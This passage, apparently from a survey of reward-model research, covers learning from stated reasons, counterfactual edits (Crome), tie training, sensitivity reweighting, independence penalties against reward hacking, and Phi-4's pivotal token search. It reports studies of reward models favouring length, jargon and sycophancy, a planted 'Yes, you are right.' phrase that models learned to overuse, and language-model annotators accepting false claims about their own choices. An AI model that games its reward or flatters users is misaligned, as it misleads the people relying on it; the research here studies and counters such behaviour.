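2. The method splits φ into a part along the reason, (φ·ψ/‖ψ‖²)ψ, and a remainder at right angles to it. The reward splits into two parts accordingly.
3. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the part of the reward that lies along the reason, so that part has to explain the preference.
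4. A second loss penalises any difference between the two trajectories in the remaining reward. A looser version only asks that this difference be smaller than the one along the reason.

A third term stops the reason from taking over the whole reward.

Suppose the reason points along the first of two coordinates and θ is (1, 1). The large red box has the vector (2, 3) and the small blue one (1, 1), so their rewards are 5 and 2. Of the gap of 3, 1 lies along the reason and 2 comes from the rest. Standard training would use the whole gap. ReCouPLe is designed to increase the part along the reason and penalises the square of the other part, which is 4 here.

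Nothing so far guarantees that the first coordinate represents size, because the network that produces φ is trainable and could learn to represent redness there instead. The experiments make this harder by combining tasks. The larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to place it in a bin, but the reason was "the cube is larger" in both tasks. Size explains both sets of labels along one shared direction, while color can do so only if the network uses something else in the scene to distinguish the tasks. A standard model trained on both tasks has a different θ for each, so it can reward red in one and blue in the other.

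The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often each model still ranked the trajectory with the larger cube higher. All models in this table trained on two tasks, either from numerical descriptions of the scene or from images:

| Training method | Picking, numerical | Placing, numerical | Picking, images | Pushing, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% | 16.7% | 67.3% |
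| Reasons as an extra score | 62.0% | 80.0% | 29.0% | 81.3% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0% | 94.0% | 70.7% | 98.7% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63.3% | 80.7% | 43.3% | 92.7% |

The 16.7 percent is far below chance, which suggests the model without reasons had learned to choose by color. Adding reasons as an extra score helped much less than separating the two parts of the reward. Removing the loss on the remaining reward lowered ReCouPLe's average accuracy with swapped colors from 87 to 73 percent.

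The strict version reached 73.3 percent on picking with 200 labeled pairs per task, more than the 69.3 percent that the model without reasons reached with 2,000. It still reached 78.3 percent when only a quarter of the pairs came with reasons. But when the models trained on four tasks, the one without reasons did better on pulling, reaching 90.7 percent compared with 86.0 percent for the strict version.

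To test transfer to a new task, the researchers trained models on pushing a puck, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it past a wall to a goal. They then tested the models on lifting the puck to a goal with no wall. Accuracy was 54.7 percent without reasons, 66.3 percent with strict ReCouPLe and 62.7 percent with the looser version. Both versions did clearly better than the model without reasons, which was close to guessing, but they still got about a third of the comparisons wrong.

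Every reason in these experiments came from a program with access to the true reward. In the puck tasks, the program chose among several true reasons and favored those that contributed most to the preference.

### Learning from what people don't mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also used the features people didn't mention. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its color and shape, they probably don't care about its weight, so the learner can swap the two mushrooms' weights and keep the label. Peng and colleagues combined these artificial pairs with direct questions about single features, such as which mushroom has the better color.

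The Canberra pair shows how much silence can add. Its feature difference for accuracy, rarity and letters was (1, 1, 2). Suppose the annotators say they chose "Canberra" because it is true. The learner infers that rarity and letters don't matter, and adds pairs that exchange one or both of them:

(1, −1, 2), (1, 1, −2), (1, −1, −2).

If all four pairs have the same 90 percent preference, the only solution is a weight of 2.197 on accuracy and zero on the others. The third artificial pair has the same feature difference as the question about the 2000 Olympics, but here the learner assumes the answer to that question instead of getting it from anyone.

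The assumption that unmentioned features are irrelevant is wrong if the annotators left out a feature that mattered. In the earlier variant where only 70 percent chose "Sydney" on the Olympics question, a learner given only truth as a reason would have predicted 90 percent. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by treating an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only for the values it takes in that comparison.

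The method was tested on simulated mushrooms with six features, of which one, three or all six affected the reward. It needed fewer examples to learn an accurate reward than learning from ordinary comparisons did, especially when only one feature mattered. In that case, a single comparison can produce up to 31 artificial ones.

They also tested it on choices between flights with eight features, using 20 reward functions and human-written descriptions. One person asked for "the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again learned faster than from comparisons alone.

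Finally, 36 people, split evenly among three kinds of feedback, each answered 30 mushroom questions. The full method again learned the most accurate rewards. Participants who also described the important features didn't take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 12 people per group. The researchers gave participants the reward functions, so the study shows that people can report a reason they have just read, which may be easier than working out their own.

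### Deliberate and accidental pairs

The Canberra pair could enter a dataset in two ways. A language model might happen to write both sentences, and an annotator would pick the better one. Or a teacher might receive the sentence with "Sydney" and correct it by replacing that word. The texts and the label are the same in both cases, but the teacher could have chosen a different word.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides a way to calculate what this adds. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward times a constant. The constant represents how reliably the person chooses, and we can set it to 1. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A correction is a choice among all the corrections the person could have made.

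Suppose the teacher could replace "Sydney" with "Canberra", "Melbourne", "Hobart" or "Perth", or leave it in place. Two explanations both predict the 90 percent preference for "Canberra" over "Sydney". Either a true answer is worth 2.197 points, or each letter is worth 1.099. The teacher would write "Canberra" with a probability of 69 percent if truth is the reason, but only 23 percent if length is, because "Melbourne" is longer. Someone who began by considering the two explanations equally likely should therefore consider truth 75 percent likely after seeing the teacher write "Canberra". The ordinary comparison with "Sydney" alone would leave them at 50 percent.

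The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use this information, so both versions of the pair produce the same update. Developers could recover some of the information by adding the teacher's other options as rejected responses. For example, "Canberra" over "Melbourne" counts against a preference for longer words. But developers would have to know those options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

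A teacher may also choose an example because it is instructive. Someone who wants to show that truth matters and length doesn't might pick the Olympics question, where the shorter name is correct. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied whether a learner should assume that people teach this way. They proved that mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher is at least as harmful as the opposite mistake, provided the teacher's behavior helps a learner who takes it at face value.

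They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with safe and dangerous tiles. Half of them were told to teach another person which tiles were safe. The learner that took behavior at face value did at least as well in both groups, though the difference in the teaching group wasn't significant. Only 70 percent of the people in that group fit the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task.

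The crowd workers who edited inference examples often left important words untouched, so a word that an editor leaves alone may still be relevant to the preference.

### From robots to text

The robot experiments show that a reward model can judge nearly all new pairs correctly and still have learned the wrong reward, but they don't show how often this happens with text. Tien and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on features they had selected. A reward model for text starts from a language model that may already represent whether a sentence is true, much as the added feature represented whether a scratch had occurred. The language model may also represent word associations, and no one can delete those from its input as the researchers deleted joint angles. Exchanging irrelevant features is also harder in text, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. For example, no one can shorten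 "Canberra" to six letters and keep it the same word.

It is sometimes possible to write real responses that differ only in irrelevant ways. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add such pairs to DPO training as ties, with each response equally likely to be the labeled winner. If d is the difference in spurious features and m is the model's current gap in implicit reward, the average gradient on those features is

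(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d.

A tie pushes the model's scores for the two responses closer together, and has no effect if they are already equal. In tests that included large language models, well-chosen ties reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones. The earlier comparison of "Hobart" with "Sydney" could serve as such a tie, but the person who adds it must already know that rarity doesn't matter.

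Researchers have also added written reasons to text preferences. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) used a language model to generate the reasons, and reported a win rate 8 to 9 percent better against the starting model with the same amount of data. The result shows that the reasons helped, but not that the trained model prefers responses for those reasons.

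### Whether people know their reasons

ReCouPLe assumes that the reasons are reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well people can explain their preferences between AI responses by asking 50 participants to choose the better of two responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, the justification page secretly showed the response they had rejected, and participants failed to notice the switch 91 percent of the time.

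One participant had compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chosen the one that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Some other justifications still matched the original choice, so people hadn't always forgotten their reasons. The page also showed only one response, and annotators who can see both while they write might do better.

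Wu also describes an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and explained the choice they had actually made. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position, so their explanations were wrong.

Using language models as annotators doesn't remove the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but some objected only because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, accepted 1.5 percent of the false claims at first, but 51.7 percent when Wu had it initially give only its choice.

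Some labels may not reflect a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

An incomplete reason can mislead a learner as much as a false one. If someone likes a robot's movement because it is quick and steady but mentions only speed, strict ReCouPLe penalises the model for giving the steadier movement any extra reward outside the direction for speed. A sincere reason may also rest on a mistaken belief, as when an annotator who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital chooses the wrong sentence "because it is true".

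## Experiments that add counterfactual pairs to reward model training

Because annotators' explanations can be wrong, some developers of text reward models choose, or have a language model choose, which attributes of an answer should matter. They edit answers to change those attributes and use the edited versions in training. These experiments have no specified true reward, so the evidence comes from benchmarks, human votes and the behavior of language models that use the rewards.

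### Editing one attribute at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. In this graph, the question Q and the answer's causal attributes C, such as accuracy, determine the true reward, R* = f(Q, C). Spurious attributes such as length don't influence the true reward, though they may be linked to the causal attributes. Length can therefore correlate with reward in the data, but it provides no further information about the reward once Q and C are known. The researchers also assume that f would stay the same with different writers and annotators, while the correlation with length might not.

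Crome builds its edited pairs as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and its two answers and names five attributes that matter for this question.
2. For each attribute, it rewrites the rejected answer to improve that attribute and the chosen answer to worsen it, with instructions to leave everything else alone.
3. A checking prompt passes or fails each rewrite.
4. Each rewrite forms a pair with its own original, and the version with the better attribute counts as the winner.

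In one published example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the relevant qualities. To worsen accuracy, it replaces the statement that greenhouse gases trap heat with one that they make the sky brighter. To improve the accuracy of the rejected answer, it adds explanations of how gases and darker land warm the planet. This second edit passes the check even though it also makes the answer longer and more complete and removes a stray reference to a missing table.

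Crome then discards pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks correctly and confidently. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original 60,000 pairs.

### Ties under an irrelevant question

Crome's other addition is a set of ties. It takes two answers to one question, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them equally good. For example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about computer cables. If d is the gap between their scores, the loss is

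−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is smallest at d = 0. This is the same kind of tie that Moya and colleagues added to DPO, but nobody has to know which features are spurious in order to write it.

The Canberra pair shows what such a tie can add. Put both sentences under "How long should I boil an egg?" Neither answers the question, so they don't differ in accuracy as answers, but they still differ in rarity and letters. The tie gives

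b + 2c = 0.

Together with a + b + 2c = 2.197 from the original question, this fixes the weight on accuracy at 2.197. The Olympics question gave the same result, but only because someone knew a question to which "Sydney" was the answer. The tie has the same limitations as the Olympics question. It can't separate rarity from length, and because neither city has much to do with eggs, word association explains the result as well as accuracy does.

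Ties can also counteract side effects of the edits. If the more accurate answer about global warming is also longer, placing both versions under an unrelated question as a tie teaches the model not to reward the extra length there. But the model could learn to ignore length only in irrelevant answers and keep rewarding it in relevant ones. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say the ties teach a model that favors bullet points to reward them only if the content is relevant, which would still let it favor them in every relevant answer.

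Labeling the pair a tie is also a value judgment. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is still true when the question is about eggs, and some people would prefer an irrelevant truth to an irrelevant falsehood. The tie label trains the model to score the two equally.

### The recovery theorem

The 2025 preprint contains a theorem about when edits to causal attributes reveal the true reward. It assumes the following:

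- There are k causal attributes C and ℓ spurious attributes S, and each is either +1 or −1.
- The true reward is a sparse quadratic, a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two of them in which few weights differ from zero.
- The learned reward may also use spurious attributes and products that contain them.
- Each edit flips one randomly chosen causal attribute. All other attributes stay as they were, including every spurious one.
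- The learner knows the exact difference in true reward for each of m edited pairs. Among the weights that fit, it picks those with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The quadratic form is flexible enough for the "is" and "isn't" example, where the reward depends on the product of two attributes. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that the error in the weights is, with high probability, at most a constant times

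T · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where T is the sum of the absolute values of all but the largest true weights. If there are few enough nonzero weights, T is zero and recovery is exact. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so a reward model could in principle cope with thousands of them that nobody has listed.

The argument is that an edit leaves S unchanged, so S by itself cancels out of the comparison, as "horror" did when both film reviews contained it. The weight on S then goes to zero only because of the learner's bias toward small weights. A network that starts out giving long answers higher rewards would get no training signal from these pairs to change that.

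Rewriting by a language model can break the assumption that spurious attributes stay fixed. The preprint acknowledges this, and its diagrams include spurious attributes that change with the causal ones. If every improvement in accuracy also adds length, the learner again has one equation with several unknowns. The same example breaks the assumption that only one causal attribute changes, since the edit for accuracy also made the answer more complete. Crome's labels record only which version is better, not the exact difference in reward.

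Even with ideal edits, the proof guarantees exact recovery only if fewer than k/80 weights are nonzero. With Crome's five attributes, every weight would have to be zero, and the general bound is looser than the error from guessing that they all are. The theorem also seems to require variety in the original answers, which isn't among its stated assumptions. If every training answer is polite, accuracy has the same value as the product of accuracy and politeness in each answer, so no edit to accuracy can show which of the two earns the reward.

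The conference version of *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) adds more experiments. It leaves out the theorem's proof and lists formal guarantees as future work, so the evidence for Crome comes from its experimental results.

### What Crome improved

The main experiments trained Gemma-2-9B-IT on UltraFeedback in two ways. A pairwise model reads both answers together and outputs which is better. The other version is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The comparison includes RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs using answers written for other questions. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent:

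| Category | Pairwise: standard | Pairwise: RRM | Pairwise: Crome | Bradley-Terry: standard | Bradley-Terry: RRM | Bradley-Terry: Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

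The 5.3-point lead over RRM in the Crome abstract is for the pairwise model. For the Bradley-Terry model, the lead is 2.0 points, most of it from Safety, and Crome does worse than RRM on both chat categories.

On reWordBench, which alters RewardBench examples in ways that should leave the correct choice the same, the pairwise Crome model beat RRM by 9.1 points on average and did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Part of that lead comes from Crome's higher accuracy on the original examples. Crome's accuracy fell 19.8 percent from its RewardBench score, and RRM's fell 21.5 percent. The one large exception to Crome's lead was a change that appends the wrong program to the right one, and vice versa, at a point where the added code never runs. Crome scored 31.1 points below RRM on this change, possibly because a model trained to react to small changes in content also reacts to code that has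 no effect.

Crome averaged 63.6 percent on RewardBench 2, compared with 62.0 for RRM. It gained 9.5 points on factuality but lost 5.6 on following precise instructions and 4.4 on mathematics.

Srivastava and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the gains. RRM didn't improve with 50 percent more data. Crome beat Gemini on RewardBench by 2.9 points, so it wasn't just copying Gemini's verdicts. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, named the attributes and wrote the edits, Crome still beat RRM, though by 2.6 points instead of 5.3. When training started from 20,000 pairs of a stronger dataset, Skywork, Crome's lead on RewardBench was about 1.8 points.

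In one ablation, the researchers replaced Gemini's attributes with five that are usually spurious (emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice). Accuracy fell substantially, so the gains depend partly on which attributes are edited. Another ablation compared kinds of ties. Ties under irrelevant questions gave the best average on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best results came from ties in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

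In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and a reward model picks one. With N = 32, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick to RRM's for 45 percent of prompts and RRM's for 22 percent, and judged the rest ties. When each reward model labeled pairs for DPO, the language model trained with Crome's labels won 59.9 percent of comparisons after a correction for length, against 56.2 percent with RRM's. Without the correction, RRM was slightly ahead.

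### Five features that language models overuse

Crome relies on the assumption that people would endorse Gemini's attributes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people directly about five features that language models overuse: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

The researchers took 100 questions for each feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question, rewrote it to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general traces of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those required expertise in language technology.

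They then measured how often four reward models preferred the version with the feature, and how often each model disagreed with the human majority. People preferred the longer version in 33.7 percent of pairs, and the reward models preferred it in 60.1 percent. For jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 percent. The models disagreed with people in 39.4 percent of pairs on average, and in more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

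The reward models and people preferred the sycophantic version about equally often, but they disagreed on 40.6 percent of pairs. Some edits also changed more than the intended feature. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labeled points and the specific one is ordinary prose, so a model may prefer the vague version simply because of its layout.

Part of the problem may come from the training data. All four models had trained on the Skywork dataset. In a sample from it, when only one of the two answers was structured, annotators chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time.

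To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected answer, and the new pair set the original chosen answer above this altered one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature and trained the reward models further on them. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

| Feature | Preference for the version with the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
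|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

The models' preferences on vagueness and jargon clearly moved closer to people's. For the other three features, the data are compatible with no change. The models had already preferred structured answers about as often as people did, so training them to dislike structure moved them away from the human rate.

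These training pairs are not minimal, because the chosen answer was already better before GPT-4o added jargon to the rejected one. A model can therefore fit the label using the original difference and learn nothing about jargon. Comparing the rejected answer with its own jargon-filled rewrite would isolate the feature, but someone would then have to judge which of the two is better. The results for vagueness and jargon show that the models still learned from the new pairs.

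### Edits as probes

*DynaCF* uses edited answers to decide how much weight to give each original pair, and does not assign preference labels to the edited answers. It makes these surface edits, such as removing bullets or filler phrases, with fixed rules rather than a language model. An edited answer must share at least 55 percent of its tokens with the original (85 percent in mathematics), and in mathematics and code it must keep every number.

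During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions. The sensitivity s of a pair is the average absolute change in its score gap, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the ranking. The pair's loss then gets the weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the chosen answer leads by 2.0 points and its lead falls to 1.6 when the bullets are removed, s is 0.4 and the pair counts for 60 percent of its normal weight. A pair that depends heavily on its formatting counts for 10 percent.

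The paper tested this method on two Qwen3 models. The biggest gains came on the Hard part of RM-Bench, where surface cues don't reliably indicate the better answer. Accuracy there rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the smaller model only improved from below chance to chance. Its accuracy on the Easy part was 91 percent with and without the method.

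Reweighting improved accuracy on the Hard part only when the researchers updated the sensitivity scores repeatedly, and more frequent updates helped more. Computing the scores once, before training, gave 38.5 percent, which is worse than no reweighting. Computing them once after a short warm-up gave 40.2 percent, still slightly below the baseline. The researchers' explanation is that a model hasn't yet formed its shortcuts before training, so early scores reduce the weight of useful pairs and miss the ones that later encourage shortcuts. Whether a pair encourages a shortcut therefore depends on the model as well as on the two texts.

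Adding the edited answers as ordinary training pairs lowered overall accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1 to 72.6 percent, or to 71.8 percent when those pairs had more weight. Both results were still above the 69.0 percent from standard training. The drop doesn't contradict Crome's results, because these edits removed surface features from winning answers and kept the label, while Crome's edits changed what the label depended on.

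Giving a pair less weight reduces how much it reinforces a shortcut, but adds no evidence against the shortcut. The method would usually have no effect on a one-token pair. Rules about bullets or filler don't change "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", and a pair without a valid edit keeps its full weight, even if the model has learned to prefer longer city names.

### A penalty without edited pairs

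Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoided editing responses. They considered it very hard to turn a response of length 100 into a true counterfactual of length 50. They aimed for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the reward would stay the same if a spurious feature Z were different and everything Z doesn't influence were unchanged.

Without counterfactual pairs they couldn't test for this, so they imposed a weaker condition, that the reward be statistically independent of Z. Developers specify Z and group the responses by it, for example into short, medium and long. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss if the distribution of rewards differs between groups. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the reward and so detects differences in spread as well as in the mean.

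In their causal graph, a reward that is invariant to length is also independent of it, but an independent reward isn't necessarily invariant. Suppose the data contain short accurate answers and long inaccurate ones. A reward of 1 point for accuracy plus 1 point for length gives every answer 1 point, so the penalty is zero, yet padding an accurate answer would raise its score to 2. A reward for accuracy alone would be invariant, but it would give the two groups different scores and incur the penalty. The causal graph excludes this case by assuming that the parts of a response that length doesn't influence are also independent of length, which may not hold in real data.

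One experiment planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with a standard reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7 percent of test prompts. The penalty reduced that share to 62.6 percent, or to 19.8 percent when the researchers applied it separately to chosen and rejected responses.

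Another experiment used film reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as music. The separate penalty reduced the bias measure for music from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74 to 56 percent. The simpler penalty reduced the bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88 percent. On restaurant reviews, the separate penalty improved both bias and accuracy. Removing a correlation can thus also remove useful information, and it isn't clear from these experiments when this happens.

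### Who decides what counts as a reason

All these methods need someone to decide which attributes are reasons to prefer an answer and which are distractions, and they treat formatting differently. Gemini listed format as a reason when the user asked for a table. The Crome ablation used formatting as an example of a spurious attribute. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models to penalize added structure although their human judges liked it, and the rules in *DynaCF* strip headings and bullets from chat answers whether or not the user wanted a list.

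Crome has an advantage here because its attributes can change with the question. But Gemini still chooses them, and Srivastava and colleagues describe them only as attributes that the language model "deems" relevant. If Gemini left out an attribute that people care about, Crome would add no edited pairs for that attribute and might label some pairs that differ in it as ties, as if it were irrelevant.

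With the penalty, whoever names Z decides what counts as spurious. In the sycophancy experiment, the prompts contained the user's tentative answer, which was correct, so "Yes, you are right." was true. Treating it as spurious was a decision about how an assistant should talk. Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that by "true" causality they mean the user's belief about what is true. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* instead leaves the decision to the person who states the preference, which again raises the question of whether people know their own reasons.

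### What higher accuracy can show

The training on jargon and vagueness changed how often the reward models preferred these features by more than 25 points, but their average RewardBench scores stayed about the same. Average scores on a benchmark like RewardBench therefore can't show which features a reward model has learned to reward.

Crome's accuracy rose on RewardBench but fell slightly, from 74.6 to 74.0 percent, on new pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset it trained on. Whether Crome came closer to the intended reason depends on whose intention counts, since its choices matched those of the people or systems that labeled UltraFeedback slightly less often. The best-of-N comparison has a related weakness, because its prompt instructed GPT-4 to judge content and mostly disregard style, formatting, length and politeness, which is close to Crome's division between causal and spurious attributes.

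More convincing evidence comes from pairs that a model would rank incorrectly if it relied on a particular irrelevant feature. Srivastava and colleagues selected 761 RewardBench pairs in which the correct answer was at least 100 tokens shorter. Crome ranked 83.2 percent of them correctly, compared with 67.7 percent for RRM and 63.5 percent for standard training. A model that rewarded only length would have ranked nearly all of them incorrectly. This is good evidence that Crome relies less on length, but it doesn't show whether the model rewards accuracy or something else that correlates with correct answers.

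Picking the answer with the highest reward is a harder test, because it favors the answers the model overrates most. On harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose from 32.2 percent when Crome chose between 2 answers to 39.4 percent when it chose among 32. With standard training it rose more, from 32.8 to 42.1 percent, so Crome helped. But if Crome's score had tracked safety on these prompts, choosing from more answers should have made the selected ones safer.

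## Training language models on pairs that differ by one token or a few

Crome's edits often changed more than the attribute they targeted, for example by making an answer longer as well as more accurate. Pairs of single tokens avoid that problem, at least in the text. In 2024, Microsoft trained a language model on about 247,000 preference pairs, each comparing two single tokens that followed the same opening text. Later work has used longer responses and either given more weight to the few tokens that differ or trained on those tokens alone.

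Most of the evidence on such data concerns whether training produces a better model when the difference between two responses is concentrated in a few tokens. It does little to establish whether the model then learns the intended reason for the preference, which is a separate question.

### Finding the token that decides an answer

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe Pivotal Token Search, the method they used to train the 14-billion-parameter model phi-4, in *Phi-4 Technical Report*.

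A language model picks each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. At any point in a solution, researchers can estimate the chance of success by having the model finish the solution many times and finding the fraction that are correct. Abdin and colleagues did this for a solution that GPT-4o wrote to a competition problem, with 529 completions after each token. The chance of success started at 31 percent. Most tokens hardly changed it, but it jumped when the model wrote "negative" and fell again when it wrote "(a)". GPT-4o would usually have written "product" instead of "negative" and "(b)" instead of "(a)".

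If this solution were the chosen response in an ordinary pair, DPO would reinforce "(a)" along with the rest of the solution, although "(a)" made failure more likely. Abdin and colleagues expect this reinforcement to be strong because the token was so improbable. Many other improbable tokens in the solution did not affect the result and would add noise to the update.

The search works like this:

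1. Take a complete solution to a question whose answer a program can check.
2. Estimate the chance of success before and after a stretch of the solution, starting with the whole.
3. If the change is below a threshold, drop the stretch. Otherwise split it in two and repeat step 2 for each part.
4. Keep any single token that changes the chance by at least the threshold.

Suppose a solution has eight tokens and the threshold is 20 points. The chance of success is 40 percent at the start, 43 percent after the fourth token and 75 percent after the eighth. The search drops the first half and splits the second. The chance is 74 percent after the sixth token, so the search also drops the last two tokens. It then finds that the fifth token alone raised the chance from 43 to 75 percent.

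This search takes fewer estimates than checking every token, but it can miss some. If the second token had raised the chance by 30 points and the third had lowered it again, the first half would show a change of only 3 points, and the search would skip both.

At each pivotal position, the prompt is the question plus the solution so far. The chosen response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is a single token that lowers it. Abdin and colleagues took both tokens from completions they had already sampled. They used only questions that the model got right between 20 and 80 percent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard problems.

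If both responses stop at the changed token, they also have no shared ending that DPO could make less likely. The preferred token itself can still become less likely, as "No" did when it was paired with "Never".

### Labels that depend on the model

One of the published pairs comes from a solution to a physics question about a helium atom striking a crystal. After the word "Given", the chosen token is "the", which leads to "the vibrational frequency", and the rejected token is "that", which leads to "that the potential interactions". Nobody could tell which token was better from "Given the" and "Given that" alone.

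In an algebra example, one continuation cross-multiplies an equation and the other multiplies both sides by each denominator separately. Both methods are valid, but cross-multiplying is the preferred continuation because the model reaches the correct answer more reliably that way. Abdin and colleagues say that with pivotal tokens, the rejected token is often a valid choice that makes the model less likely to reach the correct answer.

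We therefore know exactly why each token got its label. The chosen token raises the chance of success, and the rejected token lowers it. But the chance of success depends on the model that finishes the solution as well as on the text. If one model succeeds 70 percent of the time after cross-multiplying and 45 percent of the time with the other method, while a second model succeeds 60 and 80 percent of the time, the same two tokens get opposite labels. A label can also go out of date. If training taught the first model to handle both methods equally well, the pair would no longer reflect a difference in that model's chance of success.

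A reader can check the Canberra pair in an atlas, but no reference book can confirm the label on the algebra pair, because the evidence for it is in sampled completions that the pair doesn't include. A reward model trained on the algebra pair might learn that cross-multiplying is better mathematics, which is consistent with the label but false.

The check also covers only the final answer, so a token that leads to the right answer through bad reasoning counts as good. This matters most for multiple-choice questions, which supplied more than half of the pairs. Abdin and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests often reward clever guessing.

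### What the single-token pairs improved

The training data contained 132,859 pairs from multiple-choice questions, 76,552 from mathematics and 37,886 from programming, plus 3,000 examples about safety and questions beyond the model's knowledge. After training on these, Abdin and colleagues ran a second round of DPO on about 850,000 pairs of full-length responses. GPT-4o labeled most of them by scoring each response for accuracy, style and detail. To see what each round contributed, they also tested the model after one round without the other. The scores, in percent, were:

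| Benchmark | Before DPO | Single-token round only | Full-length round only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

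The single-token round accounts for all of the improvement on MATH. The full-length round helped more on ArenaHard, which is unsurprising because a GPT-4 model both labeled its pairs and judged the benchmark. The single-token round still raised the ArenaHard score by 9.8 points, although its labels came almost entirely from checking answers to questions rather than judging chat. Neither round helped the model follow exact instructions.

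These results show that single-token pairs can be very useful training data, but not that they were useful because they used single tokens, since the two rounds also differed in their questions, their size and the source of their labels. The ablation doesn't include a fairer test, which would use the same questions to compare single-token pairs with pairs of complete solutions, one correct and one incorrect.

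### Small revisions of whole answers

Many requests to a chatbot have no final answer that a program can check. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo revise Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers instead, a method they call CLAIR. They compared it with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts:

- **On-policy judge:** GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers from the Llama model.
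- **Off-policy judge:** the pair consists of two answers from other models, with existing judgments.
- **Stronger preferred:** GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer from scratch, which always beats the Llama model's answer.

They trained the Llama model on each dataset with DPO and four other objectives. One of these, APO-zero, explicitly pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, while DPO controls only the gap between the two. The table gives the gain in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints.

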